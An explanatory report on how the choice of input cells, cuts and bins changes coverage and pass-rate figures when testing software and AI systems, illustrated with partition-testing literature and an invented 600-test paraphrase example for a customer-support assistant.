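# How binning choices change coverage and pass rates in AI testing

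## Why testers divide inputs into cells

People who test AI systems usually summarize the results as coverage, which is how much of the range of possible inputs the tests reached, and a pass rate, which is how often the system did what it should. To compute coverage, and many kinds of pass rate, they first have to divide the possible inputs into a finite number of groups, or cells. A tester of a chatbot might separate short questions from long ones, or easy tasks from hard ones. The same test results can produce quite different figures if the inputs are divided differently.

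Testers divide inputs into cells because they cannot try them all. A University of Washington lecture on testing gives the example of a small function that takes three whole numbers, each between 1 and 10,000. Trying every combination would take a trillion runs. The *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory course outline of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), treats exhaustive testing as infeasible except in trivial cases. A system that accepts any text has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Testers therefore pick a few inputs and use each one to represent many others.

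### Equivalence partitioning and the category-partition method

The standard way to pick them is equivalence partitioning. The tester divides the inputs into classes, expecting the program to process all members of a class in the same way, and then tests one member of each. The reasoning, as ISTQB gives it, is that if one value in a class reveals a defect, any other value in that class should reveal it too. One test per class is therefore enough. (A related technique, boundary-value analysis, puts the tests at the edges of the classes.)

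Testers had worked this way since the early days of computing, without much of a system. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, turned it into a procedure with six steps:

1. The tester reads the specification, picks out functions to test separately, and lists what could affect each one, including the state of the system around it. The properties that matter become *categories*, such as the size of an array.
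2. The tester splits each category into *choices*, which are sets of similar values.
3. The tester writes down constraints, for example that two choices cannot occur together.
4. All this goes into a formal test specification, and a generator tool combines the choices into *test frames*, with at most one choice from each category.
5. The tester looks over the frames and revises the specification if some are missing, impossible or simply too many.
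6. The tester turns each frame into a test case by picking an actual value for every choice, and groups the cases into scripts.

Ostrand and Balcer illustrate the second step with a sorting program. A tester might divide the array's size into 0, 1, 2 to 100, and over 100. A tester who does this assumes that an array of 7 items is as good a test as an array of 93. Testers choose these cuts mostly from experience of where such programs go wrong. The choice also depends on what they know about the particular program, since a tester who knew that the same program allocates memory in blocks of 256 might do better to cut at 256 instead.

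Their longer example is a command called *find*, which prints every line of a file that contains a given pattern. They describe its inputs with seven categories, one with four choices, five with three, and one with two, which gives 1,944 possible frames. Many are contradictory, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, and constraints reduce the number to 678, still a lot for a simple command. Next they mark four choices as errors and keep one frame for each, assuming that a missing file, for example, produces the same error whatever the pattern is. This leaves 125. Finally, they mark three more choices as needing only one test each, which they describe as a judgement by the tester, and 40 frames remain. Forty tests, one per frame, cover the whole final list but at most 40 of the 678 frames on the earlier list, or about 6%.

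This approach assumes that any member of a class can represent the rest. Ostrand and Balcer describe two versions of this assumption. A tester looking for errors assumes that any member would expose an error as well as any other. A tester who wants confidence in the program assumes that a correct result for one member is a reason to expect correct results for all of them. The second assumption is stronger, and most coverage claims rely on it.

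One team used the method on part of a programming environment, writing 1,022 test cases for 91 procedures, and found 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the same software and reported 61 further problems, 19 of which were implementation faults. A tester using the method can miss a fault by never listing the combination that triggers it, or because the one member chosen from a class happened to work.

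### Cells, partitions and homogeneity

The terms "class", "subdomain", "block" and "bin" often mean the same thing in this field, so this report defines the ones it uses. A *dimension* is one respect in which inputs vary, such as the length of a question. A *cut* is a value at which the tester divides a continuous dimension. A *cell* is one region of the input space after the tester has made all the cuts on all the dimensions. A cell on a single dimension is a *bin*.

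According to the textbook chapter *Input Space Partitioning*, a *partition* is a set of cells that together cover every input and do not overlap. Both conditions are easy to break. If a tester groups files by whether they are in ascending, descending or arbitrary order, a file with a single entry belongs to all three groups. Dividing the length of a triangle's side into above 1, exactly 1, exactly 0 and below 0 covers every whole number but leaves out fractions between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.

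A partition that meets both conditions can still be a poor guide to where the system fails if its cells are not *homogeneous*. A cell is homogeneous if the system passes on every input in it or fails on every input in it. The term comes from Hamlet and Taylor's *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). One test is enough for a homogeneous cell, but after one pass in a mixed cell, the tester still doesn't know how many other inputs would fail.

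Hamlet and Taylor argue that testers cannot count on having homogeneous cells. If a tester knew that every cell was homogeneous, passing one test in each would prove the program correct, and there is no general way to obtain such a proof. It is easy to draw a cell around a bug after someone has found it, but testers have to choose their cells beforehand. They argue that a partition is therefore only as good as the information used to create it. They also find that running one test in each of 100 cells is worth roughly as much as running 100 random tests, so if every test passes, the tester can have high confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 25.

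### Coverage and the pass and failure figures

Suppose a partition has *k* cells, and the tester ran nᵢ tests in cell *i*, of which fᵢ failed. The table below shows four figures based on these counts. Its last column calculates them for an example with three cells: 90 tests and no failures in the first, 10 tests and 5 failures in the second, and no tests in the third.

| Figure | Formula | Toy case |
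|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (number of cells with nᵢ ≥ m) ÷ k, where m is usually 1 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Pooled pass rate | Σ(nᵢ − fᵢ) ÷ Σnᵢ | 95/100 = 95% |
| Cell-averaged pass rate | mean of (1 − fᵢ/nᵢ) over the tested cells | (100% + 50%)/2 = 75% |
| Worst-cell failure rate | largest fᵢ/nᵢ among the tested cells | 5/10 = 50% |

The pooled pass rate is calculated without using the cells, so the inputs the tester tried most often dominate it. The cell-averaged rate counts every tested cell equally, however few tests it has. An untested cell has no pass rate, so it affects coverage but neither pass rate.

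*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines coverage measures as numbers from 0 to 1 for how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program, and points out that they do not depend on whether the outputs were correct. A system that fails every test can therefore have 100% coverage. Testers also use coverage to decide when to stop. If they stop at an agreed level, the choice of cells determines how much testing they do.

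### Why AI systems strain the assumption

Homogeneity assumes that each input has a definite result, which may not be true with a language model. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that identical prompts can produce different responses even under settings meant to remove chance, because of details of the software and hardware. The variation is large enough to matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) in twelve configurations, running each ten times with nothing changed. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

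Each input to a probabilistic AI system has some probability of passing. At best, all the inputs in a cell have about the same probability, and a single test is weak evidence of what that probability is. ISTQB's syllabus for AI testers, *CTAI Syllabus v2.0* (2026), therefore recommends statistical testing and acceptance thresholds, such as 95% accuracy for an image recognition system.

Repeating each test helps, but testers then have to decide how to combine the runs. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) suggest fitting the rule to the requirement. If a response must follow a strict data format, one violation in any run should fail the test. If it should be polite, a majority of polite runs could be enough to pass. The counts fᵢ in the formulas therefore depend on how testers define a failure, even before they divide inputs into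 cells.

The category-partition method also starts from a specification, and few AI systems have one that names the input classes. According to ISTQB, requirements often begin as vague goals and get their detail only implicitly, from the training data. A sorting program's specification mentions arrays, which testers can group by size, but a company that wants its assistant to "handle refund requests" hasn't defined which wordings count as alike. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing of an agent is enough. Practitioners rely instead on project-specific judgements, such as grouping similar user queries together.

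One response is to keep the assumption but treat it openly as a guess. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) have an expert propose the classes. If a new test gives a result inconsistent with earlier results in its class, the tester may have to split the class in two. They tried this on neural networks for autonomous driving. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach. It applies the Uniformity Hypothesis from embedded software testing to machine learning, which says that two test cases with the same combination of features should behave the same way. *TopoMap* (2025) claims that nobody had applied the existing partition techniques directly to deep learning software, though Cheng and Yan's work looks like an exception.

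Many input dimensions are continuous, with no natural place to divide them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes the trade-off for an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate. Large bins can hide dangerous gaps in the testing, while small ones multiply the combinations. Five dimensions with ten bins each produce 100,000 cells, and doubling the number of bins on each dimension produces 3.2 million. The method also needs dimensions that have an order or can be given one, for example by converting times of day into ranges of light level. Many of the factors that affect a language model's output have no such order. ISTQB uses the term "input explosion problem" for the output's dependence on the user's prompt, any system prompt (standing instructions from the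 operator), settings such as temperature, and the conversation so far.

Even on an ordered scale, neighbouring inputs can behave differently. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) audits models that answer questions about images, using combined disturbances such as a blurred picture with typing errors in the question. A model could fail fewer than 1% of the combined tests even though a quarter of the requests that had passed the single-disturbance tests were vulnerable to some combination. Slightly different strengths of the same disturbance exposed different failures. Chance explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers reran them, and fewer than 1% of the matched passing cases changed. For these models at least, a bin labelled "moderate blur" could easily contain inputs that reliably pass right next to inputs that reliably fail.

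### The 600-test example

An invented example shows how the same results look under different divisions. A company tests a customer-support assistant on a standard request, such as asking for a refund, in 600 wordings. Each wording has a paraphrase distance from the standard one, from 0 (the same words) to 1 (as different as the scale allows). The company runs each wording once and marks it as a pass or a failure. The table groups the tests by tenths of the scale. A wording that falls exactly on a cut goes into the higher tenth, and a distance of exactly 1 goes into the last tenth, so each wording belongs to exactly one tenth.

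| Paraphrase distance | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 600 | 32 | 5.3% |

The assistant passed 568 of the 600 tests, a pooled pass rate of 94.7%. Most tests are close to the standard wording, where failures are rare, and no tests are beyond 0.8. The re-binned coverage figures and pass rates in later sections all come from these counts, which give exact figures for any coarser division whose cuts fall on multiples of 0.1.

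## Deciding where to cut a continuous dimension

The table above divides paraphrase distance into tenths only because tenths are convenient. There is no reason to think that the assistant treats a wording at 0.29 differently from one at 0.31. Testers usually choose cuts by spacing them evenly, putting the same number of tests in every bin, taking limits from a specification, using physical or safety thresholds, or looking for the points where the system's behaviour changes.

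Where a tester cuts a continuous dimension affects how many faults the tests find. Koroglu and Wotawa (2023), in *Continuous Domain Input Abstraction and Fault Detection Capability in Combinatorial Testing*, demonstrated this on three audio plugins. They used combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of values from several inputs, so the tester first has to reduce each continuous input to a limited set of values. Baumann, Koroglu and Wotawa (2024), in *On the Impact of Input Models on the Fault Detection Capabilities*, reached the same conclusion on a more varied set of programs. They used mutation testing, inserting small faults on purpose and counting how many the tests caught. They expect a better reduction to catch more faults without extra tests, but how to find the best one is still an open problem.

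### Equal widths and equal counts

Equal-width bins are easy to explain and reproduce, and a tester can fix them before running any tests. Their main weakness is that they depend on the scale. If the company switched to another measure of paraphrase distance, or took the logarithm of its current one, equal-width bins would group the wordings differently. Some bins can also end up crowded and others almost empty.

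Equal-count bins solve that last problem, which matters because small samples give unreliable estimates. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026), a paper on finding the groups in a dataset that differ most from the rest, excludes groups with fewer than 50 training examples from one comparison because their estimates varied too much.

The 600 tests look quite different under the two methods. The equal-count bins below contain only roughly equal numbers of tests, because cuts at multiples of 0.1 cannot divide these tests into exact thirds.

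| Method | Paraphrase distance | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0.0–0.2 | 350 | 5 | 1.4% |
| | 0.2–0.4 | 160 | 6 | 3.8% |
| | 0.4–0.6 | 65 | 9 | 13.8% |
| | 0.6–0.8 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| | 0.8–1.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Equal count | 0.0–0.1 | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| | 0.1–0.3 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| | 0.3–1.0 | 150 | 24 | 16% |

The highest failure rate in any bin is 48% with equal-width bins and 16% with equal-count bins. The last equal-count bin combines wordings that failed 5% of the time, wordings that failed 60% of the time, and a stretch from 0.8 to 1.0 that nobody tested, yet the whole bin counts as covered. Coverage is always 100% if the tester draws the bins to hold equal numbers of the tests themselves, because no such bin can be empty.

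A tester can place the cuts so that each bin holds an equal share of real customers' requests, and then check which bins the tests reach. The bins will be narrow where requests are common and wide where they are rare. This works well for estimating everyday performance, but poorly for finding out how unusual requests fail.

Setting a minimum bin size doesn't help much either. Four of the tested tenths contain fewer than 50 tests each, and 21 of the 32 failures are in them. If the company dropped those tenths, it would lose most of its failures, and if it merged them, it would no longer see how steeply the failure rate rises. Running more tests in those tenths would work better.

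### Limits from a specification, physics or safety

If a specification requires a system to behave differently above some value, that value is an obvious place to cut. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a requirement for a minimum number of images in a driving dataset. Fully annotated datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 images should pass the check, while datasets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 should fail. The cut has a clear meaning, and anyone can compare it with the requirement. The test values are less well chosen, since a checking program could put the limit anywhere between 9,000 and 11,000 and still classify all six datasets correctly.

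Some cuts look like specified limits, but the testers chose them. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) mentions an autonomous driving project that defined medium traffic as three to six vehicles to help reduce the number of scenarios. A car might well handle two and three vehicles the same way and start to perform poorly at five.

A cut at a physical threshold at least marks a real change in conditions. A tester of a self-driving car might cut road temperature at 0 °C, because water freezes there and the road becomes slippery. Testers can also draw bins around particular dangers, as aviation engineers do when they bin conditions by how critical they are. Hamlet and Taylor, who are otherwise sceptical of partitions, consider this the only way to test for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they first appear once the system is in use. To draw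 these bins, a tester could start from a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause an accident.

Such thresholds come from the environment, and the system may have different weak points. The freezing point matters for tyre grip because ice forms below it, but the camera software might fail because of low sun at any temperature. Many properties of text, such as paraphrase distance, have no such threshold to borrow.

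### Boundary-value analysis

Once the cuts are in place, many testers run extra tests right beside them. If a shop's software should accept orders of up to 500 dollars, a tester using boundary-value analysis would try orders of 500 and 501 dollars. Programmers often make mistakes at such limits, for example by writing "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to". Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022) explain in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* that these tests check whether the program behaves correctly on each side and whether the boundary is where it should be. They cite Reid's study of a real software project, in which boundary-value analysis found faults more effectively than equivalence partitioning or random testing.

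Testing is especially productive at the edge between valid and invalid inputs. According to *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space* (2018), the finished program treats many inputs there as errors even though they are valid under the specification.

All this assumes that the tester knows where the boundaries should be. Dobslaw and colleagues point out that there is no clear and objective method for finding them. Myers, who described the technique in 1979, wrote that it was hard to give a "cookbook" for it. A later British Computer Society standard calls for a model that divides the inputs into ordered sets but gives no method for building one. Its worked example starts from a specification that already states the boundaries.

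Suppose the support company calls wordings below 0.5 "close" and the rest "distant", and tests one wording at 0.49 and another at 0.51. No programmer wrote a comparison with 0.5 into the assistant, so these tests can't catch a mistake in one. If wordings around there fail about 15% of the time, both tests will pass about 72% of the time. A failure would be evidence that these wordings sometimes fail, but not that anything changes at 0.5.

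More tests would be of limited help in choosing the cut. In the example, the failure rate is 10% in the tenth below 0.5 and 20% in the tenth above it. The company would need about 200 tests in each tenth to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. It has 40 in the lower tenth and 25 in the upper. Even a clear result would show only that failures become more common across this region, and the company could have found much the same with a cut at 0.45 or 0.55.

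Boundary-value analysis still works for the parts of an AI product that do have limits. If a company instructs its assistant to pass refunds above 500 dollars to a human, tests at 500 and 501 dollars check whether the assistant follows the rule. Each amount may need to be tested in many wordings, because the assistant could apply the rule correctly in one and not in another.

Boundaries can also depend on several variables at once. Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, give the example of a + b ≤ 5, which no cut on a or b alone can reproduce. If both variables run from 0 to 5 and the tester cuts each at every whole number, there are 25 cells, and the line a + b = 5 runs through the inside of five of them. These five cells are mixed, meaning that they contain both inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't. Halving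 the bin width produces 100 cells, ten of them mixed, which reduces the mixed share of the space from 20% to 10% but quadruples the number of cells.

The benefit of finer cuts depends on the shape of the failing region. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes programs whose failing inputs form solid blocks, narrow strips or scattered points, and reports that the pattern can affect how well partition testing works. A rectangular cell can enclose a block fairly closely, but a diagonal strip crosses many cells, and isolating scattered points would take a cell for almost every failure.

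### Searching for the boundary in the system's behaviour

A tester can look for neighbouring inputs that produce different outputs, instead of choosing a cut and testing beside it. For some software, a tool can find these inputs by analysing the program. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) describes such a tool for compiled vehicle software without documentation. The tool produced 138 equivalence classes, which engineers compared with classes they had worked out themselves. A language model has no line of code that compares paraphrase distance with a threshold, so a tester has to look at its outputs.

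*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) introduced the name *boundary value exploration* for searches of this kind, intended for cases where the specification is incomplete or missing. Most of them rely on the *program derivative*, which Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, modelled on the derivative in calculus. For a program P and two inputs a and b, they first define a quotient:

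PDQ(a, b) = dₒ(P(a), P(b)) ÷ dᵢ(a, b)

Here dₒ measures the distance between the outputs and dᵢ the distance between the inputs. The program derivative at a is this quotient when b is the input closest to a. A high value means a small change in the input produced a large change in the output.

Feldt and Dobslaw tried this on two programs that were supposed to add two numbers and reject any negative input and any input or sum of 6 or more. They sampled a grid of inputs and coloured each point by how much the output changed around it. They could see, without reading the code, that the region of accepted inputs matched the specification in one program but was too large in the other, which accepted sums it should have rejected.

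*Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026) gives a small example of the search. A function reports whether a point lies inside a region. The search starts with (10, 15), which is inside, and (10, 1), which is outside. The points are 14 apart, so if two different answers count as a distance of 1, the quotient is 1/14, or about 0.07. Moving the second point to (10, 9), which is still outside, raises the quotient to 1/6, or about 0.17, and locates the boundary more precisely.

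AutoBVA, a tool built by Dobslaw and colleagues, automates this search. It measures the distance between two outputs as the difference in their printed lengths. This works for any kind of output but misses changes between outputs of equal length. According to Akbarova, the tool found unexpected behaviour in the standard library of the Julia programming language, which led to a fix.

A search for the highest quotients tends to return many similar pairs from the same stretch of boundary. SETBVE, a later tool from the same group, divides its results into cells and keeps only the best pair in each. It starts with random pairs and alters them to fill empty cells or improve full ones. It can then search around the best pairs to trace the boundary in more detail. On a function that sorts people into body mass index categories, AutoBVA found only a few points along the boundary between "normal" and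 "overweight", while SETBVE followed it across a wide range of heights and weights. In *SETBVE*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues (2026) report that the tool filled as much as 90 percentage points more of the cells than the baseline did in tests on 30 functions that take whole numbers.

However, those cells are also bins, which a tester defines by choosing properties such as input length or number of errors. Different properties would give a different coverage figure. Akbarova acknowledges that nobody has a list of a program's true boundaries to compare the results with. What counts as a boundary depends partly on the chosen distance measures and on what the tester wants to know.

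Searches of this kind can handle text. Akbarova also describes a tool that uses a language model to devise search strategies. It found boundaries in functions that take strings and lists, for a few dollars per run. But the result is a set of input pairs, and the tester still has to work out what separates the two inputs in each pair. In one pair, an address with a single dot between two letters is valid and the same address with two dots is not. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) had a language model explain such pairs and asked 27 software professionals to rate the explanations. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative, and scores for usefulness were notably low where the model had made something up.

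The functions in these studies are small programs, but the search would have problems with an assistant that sometimes fails by chance. Suppose the assistant fails 10% of the time on every wording, so there is no boundary. Any two tests then have an 18% chance of giving different results, however close the wordings are. Because the formula divides by the distance between inputs, the closest pairs with different results get the highest scores, and the search reports sharp boundaries that don't exist. A tester could instead run each wording many times and compare failure rates, but this is expensive. Even with 20 runs each, the measured rates for two wordings would often differ by 10 percentage points or more.

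### Hamlet and Taylor's dilemma

Finding every boundary might still not give testers what they want, because perfectly homogeneous cells would amount to a proof of correctness. Hamlet and Taylor show this with a partition that groups inputs by both the program's actual output and the output the specification requires. All inputs in a cell then share the same actual and required outputs, so the cell is homogeneous.

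However, Hamlet and Taylor call this partition "perfectly useless for testing" because the tester has to know which cells contain inputs to use it. Any input in a cell where the actual and required outputs differ exposes a bug, so a tester who knows that all such cells are empty has already proved the program correct. In their example, a program that classifies triangles may correctly return "equilateral" for a test with three equal sides but also call some isosceles triangles equilateral. Tests that find no such isosceles triangles don't prove that the cell is empty.

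If a partition is imperfect, a large cell may contain both passing and failing inputs. The tester then has no more guidance than before in choosing among them, and finer cuts elsewhere don't help. So the tester either has a proof, which makes testing unnecessary, or still has to decide which inputs to try.

This is a strong argument against treating full coverage as proof, but a weaker one against using cells at all. Most practical partitions lie between the two extremes. In the 600-test example, 2 of the 200 tests in the first tenth failed, so that bin is not homogeneous, but its pass rate still describes its members much better than the pass rate of the wide bin from 0.3 to 1.0 describes its own.

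Hamlet and Taylor accept that a cell in which nearly every input fails is very valuable for debugging. If a programmer is worried about one part of the code and most inputs that use it fail, the cell helps locate the fault. Once the programmer has fixed it, though, the same tests add little confidence. Hamlet and Taylor compare drawing cells around known faults to painting the target where the arrow lands. Any tester who moves the cuts after seeing the results risks doing this.

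### Believed equivalence

Cheng and Yan propose a way to work with cells that nobody has proved homogeneous. An expert divides the inputs along several dimensions (the paper's "categories"), and every input falls into exactly one bin (an "element") of each dimension. Each combination of bins is a cell. A separate function evaluates every test, for example as a pass or a failure. The system shows *believed equivalence* if all existing tests in the same cell have the same evaluation.

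In one example, a neural network detects vehicles in camera images. The images are divided by time (day or night) and by whether there is a vehicle in front, which gives four cells. If the test set has two daytime images with a vehicle in front, the definition requires the network to be right about both or wrong about both. A cell with one test or none meets this requirement automatically, so meeting it means little until cells have several tests.

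A new test may then disagree with earlier ones in its cell. Perhaps the network misses a white truck in heavy snow, though it detected the vehicles in the other images. If the engineers decide that the network is at fault, they fix it. If they decide that it is working as intended, their cells were too coarse, and they can refine them in two ways:

1. They can split a bin with a new cut, for example separating white vehicles from others. This works only if the cut separates the new test from every test that it disagrees with.
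2. They can add a new category, such as whether there is snow, with the new test in one half and all earlier tests in the other. By construction, this always removes the disagreement.

The second option is convenient, but it comes close to choosing a category to fit the failure. An unusual failure nearly always has some feature that the earlier tests lacked, and the engineers can turn that feature into a category whether or not it caused the failure. They would need new tests in snow to find out whether snow was the cause.

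Refinement also lowers coverage, because the new cells may have no tests. Cheng and Yan calculate how many tests it takes to restore coverage. With 50 categories of two elements each, covering every cell would take 2⁵⁰ tests, more than a quadrillion. They therefore use t-way coverage, which requires only that every combination of elements from any t categories appears somewhere in the tests. With m categories of at most S elements, this takes at most C(m, t) × Sᵗ tests, where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t categories out of m. For pairs (t = 2) in the 50-category example, the maximum is 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests.

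After one refinement, their limit on the extra tests is C(m, t − 1) × Sᵗ, which is 50 × 4 = 200 here. This is higher than necessary, because only combinations that involve the new element can be missing, and with 50 other categories of two elements each, there are at most 100 such pairs.

On a continuous dimension, the engineers also have to decide where to put the new cut. Ideally, the cut should be some distance from all existing tests, and inputs close to the new test should give the same result as that test. For one common type of neural network, Cheng and Yan prove that an optimizer can find the best cut exactly, but this is slow for large networks. Their practical method starts at the new test and moves in small steps towards its nearest neighbours until the evaluation changes. It then places the cut using the shortest distance at which this happened.

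They tried this on a network that keeps a car in its lane, using six inputs such as sideways speed and the previous steering angle. They evaluated each output by which of five steering classes it fell into, such as "straight" or "strong left", not by whether the steering was correct. Each input began as a single bin. In the table, the number of cells is the product of the bin counts they report, and the highest possible coverage assumes that every test fell in a different cell.

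| Tests | Bins on the six inputs | Cells | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 31, 17, 13, 11, 6, 2 | 904,332 | 1.1% |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 | 0.7% |

New cuts became rarer over time, but the number of cells still grew faster than the number of tests. By the end, more than 99% of the cells had no tests. Pairwise coverage looks much better because there are only 5,123 pairs of bins, and 80,000 tests could in principle cover them all. The cuts also depended on the order in which the tool tried the inputs. When Cheng and Yan reversed that order, the first 1,000 tests produced bins that combine into 15,552 cells instead of 50,960.

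### When a system passes only some of the time

Cheng and Yan's definition assumes one fixed result for each input, but a language model can pass and fail on the same input. If every wording in a cell had the same 90% chance of passing, ten tests would still include both passes and failures about 65% of the time, and the rule would then require splitting the cell.

In the 600-test example, all eight tenths that have tests contain both passes and failures, including the first, where 198 of 200 tests passed. If the company kept cutting until every bin held only passes or only failures, it could end up with about 60 bins, many of them drawn around a single failure. If it ran the same tests again, some of the failures would appear elsewhere. If the same wording passes on one run and fails on another, neither a cut nor a new category can separate the two results, because they come from the same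 input.

A more sensible rule for such a system is to split a bin only if its two parts have clearly different failure rates. For example, cutting the bin from 0.0 to 0.2 at 0.1 gives failure rates of 1% and 2%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three, so there is no reason to split. In the range from 0.4 to 0.8, a cut at 0.6 separates 9 failures in 65 tests from 12 failures in 25. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500, so this split is much easier to justify.

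Researchers face a similar choice when they search data for unusual groups. *Flexibly Mining Better Subgroups* (2015) explains that a good measure of such a group should account for both its size and how different it is. Otherwise a search would favour tiny groups with extreme results. The calculation above assumes that the company chose 0.6 before looking at the failures. If it tried many cuts and kept the one with the largest gap, it should confirm the difference on new tests.

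Where failures increase gradually, even this rule would eventually split almost every bin, because any small difference becomes detectable with enough tests. So the company also has to decide which differences matter. If it only wants to know where the failure rate goes above 10%, it can leave everything below 0.3 in one bin, because the rates there run from 1% to 3%. It needs a cut somewhere near 0.5 but doesn't yet have enough data to place one. The tenth just below 0.5 had 4 failures in 40 tests, so the true failure rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

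## Computing coverage

Before calculating coverage, a tester has to decide how many cells to divide the inputs into, what range of inputs to include, how many tests a cell needs to count as covered, and which combinations of dimensions to include. Any of these decisions can change coverage by tens of percentage points, even if the tests stay the same.

### Number of cells, range and minimum tests

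The table below gives the coverage of the 600 customer-support assistant tests. One column counts every bin with at least one test, and the other counts only bins with at least 30.

| Bins | Range | At least 1 test | At least 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bins | 0–1 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 5 equal bins | 0–1 | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 10 equal bins | 0–1 | 8/10 = 80% | 5/10 = 50% |
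| 9 bins (the same ten without the cut at 0.9) | 0–1 | 8/9 = 89% | 5/9 = 56% |
| 8 equal bins | 0–0.8 | 8/8 = 100% | 5/8 = 63% |

With two bins, the upper one counts as covered because it holds 50 tests, although no test falls above 0.8. Five and ten bins both show this gap, and both give 80% coverage because the gap is a fifth of the range and starts at a cut in each division. Removing the 0.9 cut of the ten-bin division merges two empty bins into one, which raises coverage to 89%. A tester could raise it further by splitting the crowded bins near the standard wording, since each split adds a covered bin if both halves contain tests.

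Ending the range at 0.8 brings coverage back to 100% with bins of the same width. This is reasonable if the company sends wordings more unusual than that to a human, because the assistant never has to answer them. But if the company chose 0.8 because its tests stopped there, it was certain to get 100%. The figure is the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know whether the company declared the range before it ran the tests.

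Because the assistant sometimes fails by chance, one test per bin is a weak minimum. At 95% confidence, one pass rules out only failure rates above 95%, while thirty passes in a row rule out failure rates above about 10%. Under the 30-test rule, the three bins from 0.5 to 0.8 no longer count as covered. They contain 17 of the 32 failures, so the company most needs more tests there.

### Random tests in several dimensions

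Most systems have more than one dimension that matters, and each new dimension multiplies the number of cells. A simple formula gives the coverage to expect. Suppose a tester draws *n* tests at random, each equally likely to land in any of *k* cells. One test misses a particular cell with probability 1 − 1/k, and all *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. The chance that the cell gets at least one test is 1 minus this. Since the chance is the same for every cell, it is also the share of cells that the tester can expect to cover:

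Expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

For large *k*, this is close to 1 − e^(−n/k), so the result depends almost entirely on the number of tests per cell. The next table applies the formula to 600 tests on three dimensions.

| Bins per dimension | Cells | Expected coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 99.2% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 7.2% | 7.5% |

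The same 600 tests would cover nearly every cell under the coarsest division and very few under the finest. With 20 bins per dimension, spreading the tests more evenly would hardly help, because 600 tests can reach at most 600 of the 8,000 cells.

Coverage falls quickly as the minimum number of tests per cell rises. Spread over 125 cells, 600 tests average 4.8 per cell, and only about 52% of the cells are expected to get five or more. If the tester requires 30 per cell, the tests can fill at most 20 cells, or 16%.

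Random testing also takes many tests to reach the last few cells. Filling all 125 cells takes about 676 random tests on average, and filling all 8,000 takes about 76,500. A tester who can choose which cell each test lands in needs only one test per cell, but some dimensions are hard to control. Setting the length of a message is easy, but writing one at a paraphrase distance of exactly 0.85 is much harder.

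The formula assumes that a test is equally likely to land in any cell. If some cells are more likely than others to receive a test, the expected coverage is lower than the formula gives. In the paraphrase example, 600 tests with an equal chance of landing in each bin would almost certainly have filled all ten instead of eight.

### t-way coverage

The usual way to limit this growth is t-way coverage, which Cheng and Yan chose for the same reason. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

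CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| ÷ |Uᵗ|

where Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of values from any *t* dimensions, and Dᵗ is the set of those combinations that appear in the data D. The result still depends on where the tester cuts the continuous dimensions.

Three dimensions with 20 bins each form 8,000 cells but only 3 × 400 = 1,200 pairs of bins, and every test covers one cell and three pairs. With 600 random tests, the expected coverage is 77.7% for pairs (2-way coverage) and 7.2% for whole cells. With 10 bins per dimension, these figures rise to 99.8% and 45.1%. If the tester counts each dimension separately (1-way coverage), expected coverage is practically 100% with either number of bins.

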